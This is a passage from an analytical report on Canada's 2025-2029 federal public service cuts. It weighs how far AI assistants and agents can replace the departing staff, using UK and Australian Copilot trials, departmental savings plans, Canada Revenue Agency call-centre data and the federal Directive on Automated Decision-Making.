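The cuts of the 1990s were deeper than either. In his 1995 budget, Finance Minister Paul Martin set out to remove about 45,000 positions, or 14 per cent, after a review of which programs the federal government should still run. Prime Minister Jean Chrétien's government also waived the early retirement penalty for many surplus employees over 50. But it achieved some of the reduction by moving whole operations out of the public service. In 1996, for example, it transferred air traffic control to a non-profit company, Nav Canada, along with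 about 6,000 employees, who left the federal headcount but kept doing the same work.

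## Can AI do the work of the staff who leave?

AI can probably do some of the work of the staff who leave, but trials of AI office assistants suggest it can do far less than the work of the 16,000 full-time equivalents that the spending review is to remove. Newer AI agents could do much more if departments rebuild whole processes around them before March 2029.

Arguments about the plan often confuse three claims: that AI is causing the cuts, that AI will make the cuts bearable, and that AI and the cuts merely coincide. The dates and the savings plans largely settle whether AI is the cause. Whether AI will make the cuts bearable depends on how much working time it frees and whether managers can turn that time into finished work.

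### Did AI cause the cuts?

The public service began to shrink in the year to March 2025. The government published its AI strategy for the public service in March 2025, launched Digital Transformation Canada in September 2026, and announced the $1 billion fund in November 2026. Departments had made 60 per cent of the planned reduction by March 2026, before either the organisation or the fund existed.

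The early losses have simpler explanations. Departments let fixed-term contracts run out after the pandemic, and a round of savings from the 2023 budget was already under way. It was to cut $3.6 billion a year by 2026-27, according to Department of Finance Canada's *Briefing binder created for the Deputy Minister of Finance* (2026). The department lists "previous savings exercises" as one reason for the drop of 40,000.

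When the current review began on 7 July 2025, ministers had to look for activities that performed badly, duplicated other work or had strayed from the core federal role. Whether AI could do the work was not a criterion. A government can order cuts of this size without AI, as Stephen Harper's did in 2012. His review removed about 19,200 full-time equivalents and 4.5 per cent of direct program spending, which excludes major transfers to individuals and other governments. The current review is to remove about 16,000 full-time equivalents and 4.9 per cent of direct program spending.

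The Department of Finance, for example, has to cut 94 full-time equivalents by 2028-29 and had made about 60 per cent of those reductions by April 2026. It credits careful planning, managing vacancies and limiting outside hiring. Its savings measures also include more automation and AI, but it cut most of the positions before those tools could have made much difference.

AI could still reduce the workforce without the losses appearing in layoff figures. The federal AI strategy tells managers to consider AI before hiring, so a manager may leave a vacancy open because a tool seems able to do the work. The job then disappears through attrition. This effect should grow as the tools improve, and it will be hard to distinguish from an ordinary hiring freeze.

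### Where the savings plans mention AI

The Government of Canada's *Comprehensive expenditure review* (2025), an annex to Budget 2025, lists savings by organisation. Twelve organisations, counting the regional development agencies as one, name AI as a way to save money or work more efficiently. Six more mention automation but not AI. None gives a dollar figure for the savings from AI alone.

Some of these plans aim to do more work with the same people. The Department of Justice wants AI to help it meet growing demand for legal services. The fisheries department wants to replace paper forms so its officers can spend more time on the water. Others come closer to replacing staff. Shared Services Canada plans to automate common requests for computer help so fewer people call, and Public Services and Procurement Canada plans to use chatbots and self-service tools.

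The annex's figures put a rough upper limit on the savings from AI. The 12 organisations together plan to save about $1.5 billion on their operations in 2028-29, before the Canada Revenue Agency reinvests part of its share. That is 12 per cent of the review's $12.8 billion for the year. Because it includes savings on offices, travel, consultants and layers of management, AI's part must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

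The "Modernising Government Operations" theme covers more than technology, despite its name. The government expects $6.95 billion from it in 2028-29, of which $2.6 billion, or 37 per cent, comes from the RCMP and Veterans Affairs. Most of that $2.6 billion is an accounting gain from paying less per gram for medical cannabis and changing how RCMP disability pensions rise with prices.

The Canada Revenue Agency gives the most specific numbers, but neither is a saving on staff. It expects automation to halve the repetitive tasks in its risk scoring, the process that picks out tax files for a closer look. If an analyst spends a fifth of the week on those tasks, that would free a tenth of the week, which the agency says it will use for complex cases. The agency also expects about $1.1 billion a year from 2028-29 by reinvesting savings in compliance and debt collection. Most of that amount depends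 on people with better tools collecting more tax.

One very small example does link automation to a quantified job cut. The Office of the Chief Actuary, which values public pension plans, plans to use new valuation systems and a self-service pension calculator for judges. Department of Finance Canada puts the reduction at 0.6 of a full-time equivalent and the saving at $199,000 a year.

The more detailed departmental plans for 2026-27 followed in March 2026. The Toronto news channel CP24 went through ten of them, and nine gave the number of jobs the review would remove.

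| Department or agency | Jobs to go by 2028-29 | AI or automation among the savings measures |
|---|---|---|
| Public Services and Procurement Canada | 1,793 | AI chatbots |
| Employment and Social Development Canada | 1,500 | AI |
| Global Affairs Canada | 1,240 | Neither |
| Health Canada | 942 | Neither |
| Statistics Canada | 900 | Neither |
| Environment and Climate Change Canada | 837 | Neither |
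| Agriculture and Agri-Food Canada | 665 | Automation |
| Shared Services Canada | Fewer than 500 | AI and automation |
| Canadian Heritage | 172 | Neither |

The three organisations that mention AI account for fewer than 3,800 of the roughly 8,500 jobs, and AI is only one of several measures at those organisations. Employment and Social Development Canada expects to go from 34,514 full-time equivalents in 2025-26 to 29,893 in 2027-28. It attributes the drop to fewer positions for passports and other partner services, lower staffing for Employment Insurance and Canada Pension Plan processing, and the end of temporary funding. AI could explain some of the lower staffing for processing, but the department does not say so.

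AI did not cause most of these cuts, but it influenced some of the later ones. Some departments are planning for fewer staff partly because they expect better software, and they have committed to the smaller workforce before finding out whether the software works.

### What ministers and unions say about replacement

In the 2025 AI strategy, Ginette Petitpas Taylor gives an assurance that AI is no replacement for public servants. Attrition makes this hard to test, because it is unclear whether AI that takes over a departed employee's work has "replaced" anyone. If a clerk retires and a chatbot answers the clerk's emails, the government can truthfully say that AI did not put anyone out of work, and the union can truthfully say that a job has gone to a machine.

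The Canadian Association of Professional Employees (CAPE), which represents federal economists, policy analysts and translators, wants technology to "support rather than replace employees". In *Canada Strong?*, its response to the 2025 budget, the union accepts that efficiency and automation are important but complains that the government said little about retraining, governance or accountability. CAPE does support some job cuts, and had lobbied for the cut of 1,000 management positions.

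PSAC is more hostile. Its national executive vice-president, Alex Silas, told CTV News that "nobody wants to talk to a robot when you're calling the federal government", CP24 reported. Silas expects longer waits for passports, Employment Insurance and tax questions, and says a caller will never get compassion from an AI. He has a point about a caller whose benefits have stopped and who can't pay the rent, but less of one about someone who wants to know at eleven at night whether a form has arrived and might be glad of any answer.

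PIPSC points out that many of its members do hands-on work, such as inspecting food. An AI assistant can help an inspector write the report, but somebody has to go to the plant and take the sample. If a department loses inspectors, it will do fewer inspections, even if AI speeds up the report writing.

### Trials of AI assistants in government offices

The Treasury Board Secretariat gave no measurements to support its claims for GCTranslate, so foreign trials are a better guide to how much time an AI assistant saves. The most useful trials tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts, summarises and searches inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs.

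In the largest British trial, 20,000 government employees in a dozen organisations had Microsoft 365 Copilot licences from 30 September to 31 December 2024. Users saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025).

That average is based on users' own estimates. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 people answered a survey in which they picked a time band, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The average uses the middle of each band and counts the top one as 60 minutes. Microsoft's dashboard recorded that about 80 per cent of licence holders used the tool in a given month, but nobody timed the work. The Government Digital Service warns readers to consider other research on the value of such self-reported savings.

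The survey could understate or overstate the time saved. Capping the top answer at an hour understates the gains of the heaviest users. But only about 36 per cent of licence holders answered, and people who like a tool are more likely to fill in a survey about it. The 82 per cent of respondents who did not want to go back to working without Copilot also had a reason to overstate their savings. Even so, 17 per cent of respondents noticed no clear saving.

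The British Department for Business and Trade looked more closely at how people used Copilot. It gave out 1,000 licences, about 70 per cent to volunteers and 30 per cent to randomly chosen staff. Licence holders kept a diary for one week in November 2024, recording each task, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. If someone threw the result away, or did the task only because Copilot made it possible, the evaluators counted the time as a loss. To check the diaries, they also watched six users and five non-users carry out tasks.

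*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), by the Department for Business and Trade, reported small time savings on most tasks, with the largest on written work. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot than without it. The evaluation found no evidence that the savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. This does not show that productivity stayed flat, because the study was not designed to measure the department's output. Only 32 per cent of participants returned a diary, and the 11 people observed were too few to support firm conclusions.

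The diaries also give some reason to doubt the 26 minutes. Roughly 320 people recorded about 1,400 uses, or four to five each in a week. To save 26 minutes a day, they would have had to save almost half an hour with each use. The Government Digital Service's highest average for any type of task was 24 minutes, for drafting documents. Some people probably left quick uses out of their diaries, but the gap is large.

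A newer evaluation found a smaller saving. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026), published in Civil Service World, reports that staff at the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs British benefits and job centres, saved an average of 19 minutes a day. The trial covered 3,549 people from October 2024 to March 2025, and 73 per cent said the quality of their work had improved. All were in central office roles, and the department left out job centre staff, whose work is closer to that of a Service Canada office.

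Australian staff estimated that Copilot cut the time they spent summarising information and writing first drafts by 50 to 70 per cent, according to the Digital Transformation Agency. The saving as a share of the whole day can be much smaller. Someone who spends 40 minutes a day on these tasks would save 20 to 28 minutes.

### From 26 minutes a day to jobs

A federal employee's standard day is 7.5 hours, so saving 26 minutes a day frees 5.8 per cent of working time. Across the 330,000 people the government wants to have in March 2029, that comes to about 19,100 full-time equivalents, more than the 16,000 the review is to remove. A minister could therefore cite a published trial to say that an off-the-shelf assistant can do the work of all the positions the review removes.

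The calculation holds only if every employee saves as much time as the people who answered the British survey, and if every minute saved goes to useful work. The next table drops these assumptions one at a time. The 19 minutes and the 80 per cent come from the trials, but the last three discounts are illustrative guesses.

| Assumption | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| All 330,000 employees save 26 minutes a day | 19,100 |
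| They save 19 minutes, as at the Department for Work and Pensions | 13,900 |
| Only 80 per cent of them use the tool | 11,100 |
| Checking and correcting takes up a quarter of the time saved | 8,400 |
| 30 per cent of employees do little desk work | 5,900 |
| Managers can turn half of the remaining time into whole jobs | 2,900 |

The result is 18 per cent of the review's 16,000. More optimistic guesses for the last three rows (10 per cent for checking, 15 per cent away from desks, three-quarters of the time usable) give about 6,400, or 40 per cent. Both estimates suggest that a 2024-style office assistant is useful but falls well short of covering the work of all 16,000.

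Estimates of the time AI saves should separately subtract the time spent checking its output, which people often forget to count. Respondents in the Department for Business and Trade's trial found made-up information in Copilot's output, and they were inconsistent about checking it. An employee who skips the check appears to save more time, but a colleague may later spend that time fixing the mistake.

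The last row matters most for staffing. If about 17 people save 26 minutes each, together they free one working day. In a processing centre where 170 clerks handle the same kind of claim, a manager can pool that time and run the unit with 160. In a policy branch where five analysts each know a different subject, the same tool saves a little over two hours a day in total, but the branch can't cut a job because nobody else knows the fifth analyst's files.

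Employees may also put the time AI saves them to good use without reducing the need for staff. Over 70 per cent of users in the cross-government trial said they spent less time searching for information and doing mundane tasks, and more time on strategic work. That may well improve the work, but they can't use the same hours to cover for a colleague who has left.

Surveys like these could become less reliable in Canada. The British participants wanted to keep the tool, so they had good reason to praise it. Canadian public servants who have just been notified that their jobs may be at risk might not report that AI saves them half an hour, because they have reason to hide it.

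### How many jobs would pay for the fund?

The Government Transformation Fund has a much easier target if it only has to pay for itself. An employee costs about $147,000 a year, based on the 2023 average salary of $98,153 plus 50% for benefits. The fund's average spending of $200 million a year equals the cost of about 1,360 jobs, or about 2,040 counting salary alone.

The lower number is 0.4 per cent of a workforce of 330,000, or less than two minutes of work per person per day. Any reasonably good set of projects should save that much. Replacing the work of all 16,000 would require saving nearly twelve times as much.

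The break-even calculation compares costs and doesn't show whether the projects will work. The Phoenix pay system also had a good business case, and it failed. The calculation also leaves out subscriptions, maintenance and the staff who run the new systems, and it counts savings only if the government actually stops paying a salary. But a good system keeps saving time after its construction is paid for, so comparing one year's spending with one year's salaries somewhat understates the fund's value.

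### Faster individual work and finished work

Programmers are a useful test of what happens after AI speeds up individual work, because their AI tools are among the best and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) used such records, rather than a survey, to follow 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise.

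*AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent. Downloads did not rise to match. People still have to decide what to build, review and test it, and persuade others to use it.

Government files have the same sort of bottleneck. Suppose drafting takes 30 per cent of the staff time on a benefit decision, and AI makes drafting three times as fast. Total staff time falls by 20 per cent. Even instant drafting would save only 30 per cent, because staff spend the rest of their time getting records from a doctor or employer, talking to the applicant and having someone with the legal authority sign. The applicant may not notice any change if most of the delay comes from waiting for the doctor's records.

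Departments can ease the bottleneck by removing approvals and letting routine cases skip steps. That takes managers who know the process well and have time to redesign it. The current cuts are removing 1,000 executives and thousands of experienced staff through early retirement. Some of those executives were probably the extra layer of approval, but others could have led the redesign.

### AI agents since the trials

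All the British trials began in the autumn of 2024, and AI has changed a lot since then. Civil servants at the time used Copilot to produce a draft or a summary on request. Agents now carry out long tasks by themselves, using software and correcting their own mistakes.

AI agents have improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index, which measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. A trial from before that jump is a poor guide to what AI could do in a federal office in 2029, and the estimate of 2,900 to 6,400 jobs may be much too low.

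Agents could also avoid the problem of time being saved in small, scattered amounts, since they can take over a whole case. In a unit of 200 officers, for example, a system might settle the easiest 30 per cent of claims without them. If those claims are quick and take up only 15 per cent of the officers' time, the system frees 30 jobs rather than the 60 its share of claims would suggest, less the people who check samples and deal with appeals. A manager can still plan around 30 jobs in one place, which is not true of nine minutes saved here and there on scheduling meetings.

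Unlike a freelance project that comes with a clear brief and all the necessary files, a federal case may involve a database from the 1970s, a medical record the AI agent has no permission to open, and a law that requires an official to decide. A better model would solve only some of these problems, but the fund could pay to fix problems like these. The optimistic case is therefore reasonable, but it depends on departments finishing difficult IT projects by early 2029, when 40 per cent or more of the fund's money may still be unspent.

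I am less worried about the order of events in tax processing, where departments have clean data and millions of similar files, than in small regulators and laboratories.

The tax agency can rehire temporary staff for a busy season if the software works poorly, but a laboratory that loses its only specialist in a crop disease may need years to train another.

### Britain and Australia

British ministers have been more open about replacing staff. In March 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, cited AI in defending a 15 per cent savings target and spoke of "using more technology to do some of those jobs", according to Computing's *AI and technology tasked with cutting civil service costs by 15%*. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the number of civil servants would "almost certainly" fall as AI spread, but refused to set an "arbitrary overall figure". Canada has set a precise figure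 for its workforce but has been vague about AI's part in reaching it.

The British government hoped to save at least £2.2 billion a year on back-office work by 2030. Jeni Tennison, who runs the campaign group Connected by Data, warned in the British magazine the Big Issue of "careless cuts excused by overinflated claims about AI's capabilities". Her warning fits the Canadian plan fairly well, though Ottawa has made few numerical claims about AI that could be called inflated.

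The Institute for Government, a London think tank, accepts that technology will lower costs, especially in the largest departments, but doubts the scale of the savings politicians have proposed. When the Conservative politician Mel Stride proposed saving £8 billion a year on the civil service, the institute called that "dubious" and thought £1 billion to £2 billion more plausible. It pointed out that redundancies are expensive and that bigger savings require politicians to say which functions government should stop performing. It also called back-office savings on the scale Reeves planned "a fiction", because front-line services such as job centres and probation make up much of what the civil service does.

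British departments agreed in 2025 to cut their administration budgets by 16 per cent by 2029-30. The institute estimated that this could take about 40,000 job cuts, according to *SR25 admin efficiency savings could require 40,000 job cuts, think tank estimates* (Markson, 2026), and did not expect voluntary departures alone to be enough. Canada has an advantage here because it has already made more than half of its reduction, mostly without forcing out permanent staff.

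Australia's treasurer, by contrast, has said that AI would not lead to public service job cuts. If that promise holds, the time that Copilot saves Australian officials has to go into more or better work, and voters can check whether queues get shorter. Canada is cutting staff before much of the expected gain has arrived, so if the technology falls short, some work will not get done.

Britain now has some results as well as forecasts. Departments reported £9.2 billion of efficiencies in 2025-26, according to HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026). The Treasury defines an efficiency as getting the same output for less money, or more output for the same money, and deducts the cost of making the change. Technology and digital transformation accounted for £366 million, or 4 per cent. Workforce measures, including smaller headcounts and pay restraint, accounted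 for 21 per cent.

The 4 per cent probably understates technology's contribution, because departments did not break down about a quarter of the total by type and redesigned digital services are counted under another heading. The figures are also the departments' own and were not independently audited. The Institute for Government's *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures* (2026) urged the chancellor, John Healey, to publish as much detail as the previous government had. Still, technology was the smallest of the six categories in the Treasury's breakdown, after ministers had spent more than a year promising savings from AI.

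Readers can't calculate the equivalent percentage for Canada from the budget annex because the government put AI under the same heading as office space, consultants, travel and the price of medical cannabis.

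## What is happening to public services?

The decline in service is clearest on the Canada Revenue Agency's phone lines, which got much worse from 2023 to mid-2025 and improved after the agency kept and rehired staff. The worst results came before the current spending review began cutting budgets in April 2026, so the review did not cause them. It is too early to measure the review's effect on employment insurance, passports and immigration, because its first year ends in March 2027 and departments usually publish their results the following autumn.

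### Tax helplines before and after the staff losses

The tax agency's standard is to answer 65 per cent of calls within 15 minutes. Before 2019-20 it aimed to answer 80 per cent within two minutes, but it kept the queue short by blocking many callers before they could join it. The yearly results below come from the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025).

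| Fiscal year | Contact centre agents | Calls answered within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019-20 | 3,517 | 43% |
| 2020-21 | 5,323 | 33% |
| 2021-22 | 7,186 | 54% |
| 2022-23 | 7,782 | 70% |
| 2023-24 | 5,837 | 49% |
| 2024-25 | 4,547 | 18% |

By the end of May 2025 the agency had 3,530 agents, and in June they answered only 5 per cent of calls within 15 minutes. The average wait in 2024-25 was 31 minutes, twice as long as the year before. The agency also sent 8.6 million calls to its automated service with no option of speaking to anyone, up from 1.4 million a year earlier.

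Rising demand appears to have contributed more to the decline than the reduction in agents. The number of calls rose by 30 per cent in 2024-25, to 32.2 million, while agents answered 17 per cent fewer calls than the year before. The share of calls reaching an agent fell from 50 to 32 per cent. If agents had answered the same number as the year before, it would still have fallen to 39 per cent.

But a shortage of agents also creates demand, because people who can't get through call again. The Canada Revenue Agency gets 25 to 32 million calls a year, but only about 16 to 17 million are from unique callers, according to *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency's briefing notes for a hearing on the audit. These figures don't show how many of the extra calls in 2024-25 came from new needs and how many from people redialling.

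Calls also became longer, from about 10 minutes in 2019-20 to 16 minutes in 2024-25. This cut the number of calls an agent could take in an hour from six to fewer than four, so the agency could handle about a fifth fewer calls even with 29 per cent more agents than in 2019-20. The agency attributes the longer calls to more complex questions and more identity checks. It could recover some of that time without hiring anyone. The auditors found that checking identity with personal questions took five minutes on average, compared with two minutes using a code sent to the caller's phone.

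### How often callers got the right answer

Between February and May 2025, the auditors made 150 calls to the agency's general lines and asked questions that did not depend on a particular taxpayer's file. Agents answered accurately 17 per cent of the time on individual taxes, 56 per cent on benefits and 54 per cent on business taxes.

General questions, the source of the 17 per cent figure that made headlines, account for only about a fifth of the calls that agents answer. Most callers ask about their own account. In recordings of those calls, the auditors found that 93 per cent of answers on individual taxes were accurate, although many callers only needed help getting into the online portal. In the recordings of general questions, 50 per cent of answers were accurate. Weighting the two kinds of call by how common they are gives an overall accuracy of 78 to 84 per cent, which means roughly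 one caller in five gets a wrong answer. The lower estimate uses the test calls to measure accuracy on general questions, and the higher one uses the recordings.

The Canada Revenue Agency reports much better results. It told MPs that its accuracy on account questions was 94 per cent and that the Auditor General had confirmed this. She confirmed it for individual taxes and benefits, but accuracy on account questions about business taxes was only 71 per cent. The agency's *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026) puts overall accuracy at 92 per cent. Its *Continuous service improvement at the CRA* gives 94 per cent for general questions and 91 per cent for account questions, whereas the auditors found that account questions were answered more accurately than general ones.

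The auditors listened to only 51 recordings for each type of enquiry, so the 50 per cent figure is probably based on about ten calls. They also chose the questions for their test calls, and those questions may have been harder than usual. Neither point is nearly enough to explain a gap between 17 and 94 per cent. Lenient marking by the agency is a more likely reason. In one case, an agency reviewer rated a call accurate after checking a single answer, and the agent's other answers were wrong.

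The agency based only 9 per cent of an agent's performance score on accuracy and completeness, and 45 per cent on call length and keeping to the schedule. An agent who spent an extra five minutes finding the right rule could therefore score lower than one who guessed. The agency promised to finish reviewing this system by September 2026, but in July 2025 it had cut its quality checks from eight calls a month per agent to five because of budget constraints.

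### The chatbot

The auditors also asked Charlie, the agency's chatbot, six tax questions, and it answered two correctly. Other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. Six questions are too few to measure accuracy, and CFJC Today (2025) reported that the version tested chose from scripted answers. The result is therefore weak evidence about the generative version that replaced it in November 2025.

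The agency's tests before that release suggested about 90 per cent accuracy, according to Unpublished's *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (2025). People had asked Charlie more than 18 million questions over nearly six years, so the $18 million works out to about a dollar per question, much less than the cost of 16 minutes of an employee's time. But the agency's chatbot answered 1.5 million questions from April to August 2025, and at 90 per cent accuracy, 150,000 of those answers would have been wrong.

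The agency argues that chatbot sessions replace phone calls. Some sessions must, but a user who gets a confusing answer may phone anyway, and one who gets a convincing but wrong answer may file an incorrect tax return. To show a saving, the agency would need to track how many chatbot users call within the next few days.

### What the tax agency changed

In May 2025, the agency let 1,300 fixed-term contracts in its contact centres expire. In September, it began a 100-day improvement plan, in which it kept 850 agents whose contracts were about to end and planned to rehire about 400 more by October. It paid for them by moving money from other work. The share of callers it answered rose from 37 per cent around the start of July to 70 per cent in mid-September. CP24 (2025) reported that Melanie Serjak, an assistant commissioner, said the agency would keep to 70 per cent but that answering every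 call was "just not sustainable".

The figure had reached 95 per cent by January 2026, according to the Government of Canada's *Service Improvement Request — Contact Centre Reporting*, in which the Taxpayers' Ombudsperson asked the agency for better data. It was 79 per cent for the period ending 12 June 2026.

These percentages are not comparable with those in the table above, because they measure "unique callers answered". The agency counts each phone number once a week and ignores how long the caller waited. If the system turns someone away three times on Monday and an agent answers on Thursday after a 50-minute wait, that caller counts as answered. Agents answered 10.4 million calls in 2024-25. Dividing that by 16 to 17 million unique callers gives 61 to 65 per cent, which is close to the new target of 70 per cent, although the same year scored 18 per cent on the old measure. The Ombudsperson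 has asked the agency to publish average waits, abandoned calls and calls sent to automated services.

Even so, the agency did improve, from 37 per cent in 2025 to 79 per cent in 2026 on the same measure and at nearly the same time of year. It had aimed for 4,500 agents during the 2026 tax season, about as many as in March 2025, so extra staff may not fully explain the improvement. One online fix lets people who are locked out of their accounts register again without calling. The agency expected it to divert about 300,000 calls a year, only about 1 per cent of the total.

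Complaints to the Ombudsperson about the agency in 2025-26 were the highest in three years, according to the Government of Canada's *Annual Report 2025–2026*. That year includes the summer of 2025, when service was very poor, so the complaints don't rule out improvement since then.

Paperwork shows a different problem. The agency's processing times in mid-2026 were good for simple requests and very poor for complicated ones.

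| Request | Current time | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Routine child benefit application | 2 weeks | 8 weeks online, 11 on paper |
| Disability tax credit | 7 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Routine change to a tax return | About 9 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Complex change to a tax return | About 43 weeks | 20 weeks |

Automation helps most with the requests in the first row. Those in the last row depend on experienced staff, who will be harder for the agency to replace.

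### Employment insurance, passports and immigration

All three services have published standards, but waiting times also depend on things that departments don't control.

| Service | Main standard | What else changes the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Employment insurance | A payment or a refusal notice within 28 days, for 80% of claims | Layoffs |
| Passports | 10 business days at a passport office, 20 by mail | Travel and the ten-year renewal cycle |
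| Skilled immigration through Express Entry | Six months, for 80% of applications | How many people the government decides to admit |

In 2022, demand for travel returned all at once, and people camped outside passport offices even though the public service was growing quickly. A department can also lose staff without longer waits if applications fall. When ministers lower the number of permanent residents they will admit, people already in the immigration queue may wait longer no matter how fast officers work.

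To isolate the effect of the cuts, departments would have to publish the number of applications, the staff hours spent on them and the number of finished cases alongside waiting times. If applications were steady and finished cases fell in line with staff hours, the cuts would be the obvious explanation.

### Is the government protecting core services?

Ministers tell critics that they are protecting core services and looking for savings in administration. They also point out that some departments have a lower savings target. But those departments do not include the tax agency, the immigration department or Employment and Social Development Canada, which together handle most people's dealings with the federal government.

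Employment and Social Development Canada is a good test because it runs employment insurance, public pensions and passport services. Cliff Groen, its associate deputy minister, appeared before a Commons committee on 21 April 2026. The department's *OGGO Committee briefing binder* (2026) promises that employment insurance, the Canada Pension Plan and Old Age Security "will not be reduced". This protects the amount people receive but doesn't guarantee that they will receive it on time.

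The binder also gives the department's planned staff in full-time equivalents. The percentages here are calculated from those figures.

| Area | 2025-26 | 2028-29 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment insurance, skills and learning | 15,757 | 10,351 | −34% |
| Pensions and benefits | 7,548 | 4,861 | −36% |
| Passports and other work for other departments | 4,045 | 2,297 | −43% |
| Internal services | 5,818 | 4,920 | −15% |
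| Whole department | 34,514 | 23,525 | −32% |

Under these plans, the areas that serve the public would shrink more than twice as fast as the administration that supports them, which is the opposite of what ministers describe.

The department explains, reasonably, that its plans include only money the government has already approved, and that much of the processing of employment insurance and pensions runs on temporary funding ministers could still renew. The spending review accounts for only about 1,500 of the 11,000 full-time equivalents that would be lost. The plans therefore show what will happen if ministers do nothing, and the ministers' promise to protect services depends on decisions they had not made when the department wrote the plans.

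The dollar savings don't match the emphasis on efficiency either. Of the $780.5 million the department must save each year by 2028-29, $628.5 million, or 81 per cent, comes from "recalibrating" programs, which includes reducing or ending some. Modernising operations provides 13 per cent. The department also wants to use fewer consultants, but it estimates that consultants paid by the day cost about a tenth of the $998.5 million it spent on professional services in 2024-25, so ending all of that work would save about $100 million, an eighth of the target.

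The department's AI tools are useful, but the work they save is small compared with the planned staff cuts. One tool reads comments on the forms that employers submit when someone leaves a job, and saves "thousands of processing hours annually". Another, still in development, will read paper pension forms and save tens of thousands of hours. Even 100,000 hours is the work of about 56 people at 1,800 hours each, whereas the pensions and benefits area is due to lose almost 2,700 full-time equivalents. The benefit to the public is clearer with an online tool for social insurance numbers, which has cut some waits from several days to minutes.

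The department has evidence for one of its claims, that most of the review's job reductions are in the Ottawa area. This should spare many of the regional offices where people apply in person.

### The Centre's list of 282 cuts

On 16 November 2026, the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives published the most detailed case against the cuts. Macdonald's study includes accounts from front-line workers and lists 282 cuts by department. It groups them into seven themes, including an "explosion of wait times", weaker enforcement of the law, compromised safety, harm to Indigenous people and less preparation for climate change. The Centre's estimate of $54 billion in cuts over four years roughly matches the government's figure of $60 billion over five, so the two sides disagree mainly about the consequences.

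The Centre has opposed the cuts from the start, which readers should consider when weighing its evidence. Workers know things that published statistics don't show, such as which inspection a team has stopped doing or which specialist nobody replaced. A specific account can therefore establish that a problem exists and how it arose, but not how common it is, because people with bad experiences are more likely to come forward and may also fear for their own jobs. A list of 282 cuts is limited in a similar way, because a cancelled newsletter counts as much as a closed laboratory.

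The way an organisation asks for accounts can also affect how reliable they are. The Public Service Alliance of Canada ran a four-question survey inviting federal workers to describe the effects of cutbacks, and promised to publish their stories anonymously. In the introduction, the union said of the cutbacks that it was tracking "how harmful they will be". Anonymity makes it safer for workers to be candid, but also makes their accounts harder to check.

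The effect of the cuts is hardest to judge in public safety. *Public service cuts putting Canadians at risk from climate disasters* (Morrison, 2026) reports that on 5 August 2026, with just over 700 wildfires burning across the country, PIPSC held a rally against cuts to staff who forecast floods, monitor smoke and turn satellite data into emergency maps. The fires show why this work matters, but they don't show that any cut delayed a warning. To find out, investigators would have to compare when forecasts and maps went out before and after the staff left, which is worth doing without waiting for a disaster to force it.

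The Centre's earlier forecasts have a mixed record. In July 2025 Macdonald warned that the public service could lose up to 57,000 employees by 2028, The Canadian Press reported. In that November's budget, the government planned to cut about 28,000 over a slightly longer period. But he correctly predicted that the government would offer older employees a way to leave early and that fixed-term staff would be among the first to go. His prediction of longer waits and more errors is worth taking seriously, though the tax agency's recovery shows that a department can reverse some of the damage if it acts quickly.

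### Staff leave before the new systems arrive

The government's plan has a timing problem. The staff cuts are due to finish two years before the Government Transformation Fund ends, and a project funded in the fund's last year may not save any staff time until well after that.

Moving Old Age Security to a new platform took eight years. Even a new phone system takes years. The government signed the contract for the tax agency's current one in October 2015, and the agency began using it in November 2018. It awarded the contract for a replacement in July 2025 and planned to start moving over in the autumn of 2026. If the replacement took as long as the current system did, it would be ready in August 2028, ten months after support for the current system ends.

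A gap of even two years can do lasting damage because unfinished cases pile up. Suppose an office receives 10,000 applications a month and has 100 officers who each complete 100 a month. If ten officers leave, the backlog grows by 1,000 a month and reaches 24,000 after two years. A new system then makes each remaining officer 15 per cent faster, which is a good result for an IT project. The office can now complete 10,350 applications a month, only 350 more than it receives, so clearing the backlog will take nearly six years.

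A department can avoid this by keeping enough temporary staff until the new system has got through a busy season. The tax agency did something similar in 2025, after it had already let people go. It was able to because there were trained agents it could bring back and money it could take from elsewhere. Both will be scarcer by 2028, after the early retirements and two more years of budget reductions.

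## What rules apply when a department uses AI?

Canada has no general law on the government's use of AI. When a department uses software to help decide something about a person, it must follow the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. It must also follow older laws on privacy, languages and fair procedure. The directive's written requirements are fairly demanding, but it does not cover the tax agency, and nobody outside government routinely checks whether departments comply.

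### Which systems the directive covers

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to technology that assists or replaces human judgment in an "administrative decision", meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The software does not have to be AI, and a system is covered even if an official makes the final decision.

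| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Sorting applications by complexity, using criteria the software worked out | Sorting applications by age or province, where the law sets the rule |
| Summarising a client's file for an officer who decides eligibility | Summarising an unclassified news article for colleagues |
| A chatbot that recommends a course of action to officers | A chatbot that directs the public to government websites |
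| Screening résumés to choose whom to interview | Checking that an applicant filled in every mandatory field |

The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under the law that created it, though it can follow the directive voluntarily. The exemption is a serious gap because the agency makes decisions about nearly every adult in the country and plans to automate more of its risk scoring.

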